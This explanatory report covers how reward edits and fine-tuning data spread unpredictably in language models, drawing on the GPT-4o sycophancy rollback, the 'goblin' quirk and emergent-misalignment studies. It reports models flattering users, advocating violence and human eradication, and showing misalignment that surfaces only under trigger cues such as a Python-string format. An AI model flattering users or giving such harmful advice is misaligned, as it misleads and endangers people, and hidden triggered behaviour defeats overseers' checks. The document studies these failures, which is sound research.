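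The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used to build the new reward. This was like judging a kidney exchange's new plan by the edited weights that produced it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

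OpenAI's account is strong evidence that separately tested changes can combine badly, because the company is admitting this about its own changes, against its interest. It is weaker evidence about the ratings signal because it includes neither the weights nor the results of retraining with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

### Goblins outside their enclosure

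OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to check for them, and they found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched.

The source was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained either word, which nobody had intended.

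Training applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet as mentions of the creatures increased in Nerdy answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Goblins were still far more common in Nerdy answers, which made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per answer as elsewhere.

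The habit of mentioning goblins persisted after OpenAI removed the reward. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company therefore instructed the model not to mention goblins in its coding tool.

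Once someone deletes a weight from an exact optimizer and reruns it, the old weight no longer affects the solution, except where there are ties. A trained model still carries the effects of a training signal after the signal is deleted, so OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly only because it had kept the earlier version.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication. Betley's group named the effect emergent misalignment.

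Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Models fine-tuned on correct code for the same requests did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had an even stronger effect than training on insecure code. The researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. This experiment is the closest of these to editing a reward, because the model received only a score and no bad examples to copy.

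These edits covered narrow subjects, but the amount of bad data was not small. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong or 75 percent of the code was insecure.

To explain the spread, they looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger after the bad training. One of these patterns also responds to text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original text. On this account, training a model to write insecure code strengthens a malicious character, and the model then also expresses that character's opinions on other subjects, such as humanity.

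Training on just 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, but later work makes this result less reassuring. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

Some repairs only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 percent when the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish.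 The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The same group found a gap in one of the original controls. Betley's team had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. But GPT-4.1 trained on that data does show broad misalignment when the test questions contain cues similar to those in the data.

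### The same edit in eight models

In the widest comparison, the choice of model seemed to matter as much as the edit. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 harmful or incorrect datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the training subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted.

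Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, so some of its score may reflect lost ability rather than malice. The edit to Qwen may have stayed local because it reached little of the model. The fine-tuning method adjusts only certain components, and in 48 of Qwen's 64 layers it did not adjust the part that combines information across words. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much a second run would differ.

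They also found that a single overall score can hide a change. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most studies use, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

An edit with no harmful content can still have effects elsewhere. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 3,667 exchanges to sound warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

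As a control, the researchers trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors. Warmth training hardly changed scores in mathematics or refusals of harmful requests, and only the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. A developer who tested only those three areas would have concluded that the edit changed little besides tone.

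### Turning one reward weight up and down

Few studies change a single reward weight and keep everything else fixed, which is the nearest equivalent to varying a bonus in a kidney exchange. In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a clear change came only at 0.25. The researchers argue that brevity is easier to learn than mathematics, so the model earns the easy reward first whatever its weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using model, warns of the same problem with a five-term reward.

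The usual training method is another reason. It samples a group of answers to each question and rescales their total rewards, so that only their relative standing matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a short answer earns *w*, and the group has two answers.

| The two answers | Total rewards | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short; correct and long | 1 + *w*; 1 | +0.71; −0.71 |
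| Correct and long; wrong and short, with *w* below 1 | 1; *w* | +0.71; −0.71 |
| Correct and long; wrong and short, with *w* above 1 | 1; *w* | −0.71; +0.71 |

The top row holds for any positive *w*, even a millionth. When both answers are correct, length determines the update at full strength, like a priority that only breaks ties. Larger groups, such as the 16 answers Liu and colleagues used, weaken this effect but don't remove it.

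Liu and colleagues got more predictable results by giving the length reward only for correct answers. Lowering the reward's weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. The secondary goal, length, counted only once the main goal, correctness, was met, as in a kidney exchange that uses its scores only to break ties.

Giving a quality more weight in training can even lower a model's score on that quality. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to draw business process diagrams and scored the diagrams for syntax, readability and faithfulness to a description. A Llama model scored 0.926 on syntax when the three qualities had equal weight, but 0.662 when syntax had 60 percent of the weight. Readability and faithfulness also fell when each was emphasized. A Qwen model's syntax score hardly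 changed when syntax got the extra weight.

Some of this may be noise. Rombach and colleagues also trained with two mathematically equivalent versions of the equal-weight reward. The Llama model's syntax scores under the two versions were 0.926 and 0.869 with preparatory fine-tuning, and 0.664 and 0.839 without it. Scores can therefore differ by 0.175 without any change to the objective. The fall of 0.264 is larger, but not by enough to treat its exact size as the effect of the weight.

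*SCRIBE* (2026) divides the reward between good intermediate steps and good final results. If giving more weight to final results always improved them, they would be best in the top row.

| Weight on steps | Weight on results | Competition mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

Rewarding the steps presumably helps the model learn how to reach good results, which an exact optimizer would not need.

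### Re-solving and retraining

An optimizer takes a complete problem and returns the best solution, whereas training adjusts an existing model slightly with each batch of examples. The result of training therefore also depends on the starting model and on which answers it happened to try. With the same equal-weight reward, Rombach's Llama model scored 0.926 or 0.664 on syntax, depending on whether it had the preparatory fine-tuning.

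If there are no ties, a bonus on one edge of a matching can change only the chain that passes through that edge. A language model has no separate chains, because the same parameters produce its answers about code, fish and holidays. An update meant for one subject can therefore alter any of the others.

A developer also cannot infer the model's new goal from its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI give the example of a model that starts using a particular programming construct after learning that its grader likes it. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that the user likes the construct too, or training may simply have made the construct more salient. The model would behave differently under each explanation when the grader and the user disagree.

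Part of the mathematics does survive in an idealized form. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which resembles the charge for each driver who gets a new rider. If training found the exact optimum of reward minus penalty, the probability of each answer would be

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this formula to prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates, in the starting model's own answers, with exp(β × reward).

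Suppose a model flatters in 10 percent of its answers, and a new reward scores every flattering answer slightly higher than the rest. If β times that advantage is 0.1, flattery rises to about 11 percent. At 1 it reaches 23 percent, and at 3 it reaches 69 percent. The share rises smoothly along a curve that steepens and then levels off. A model that had flattered in one answer in a thousand would reach only 2 percent at 3, so the same edit could have a large effect in one model and almost none in another. The curve can also change direction when rewards vary between answers. If flattery scores worse on average but a few rare flattering answers score extremely high, flattery can fall at first and then rise as β grows and those few answers dominate.

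At that ideal optimum, the proof that a favoured quantity can't fall would still apply on the training questions, as would the loss bounds, if the penalty is counted as part of the objective. But real training stops short of the optimum and may not even follow the stated weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the method of Liu and colleagues effectively divides each reward's weight by how much that reward varies among the answers to a question. If four answers are almost equally short, their trivial differences in length get a large weight. People also use the model on questions outside the training set, where no version of the proof applies.

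Developers therefore have to rely on warning signs instead of calculation. Wang and colleagues saw the malicious-character pattern strengthen when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, while their behavioural test still read zero. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a related proposal to flag suspicious training data by measuring how strongly it points towards traits such as malice. All of these methods need someone to know which trait to look for, and in the goblin case nobody at OpenAI was looking for the trait that appeared.
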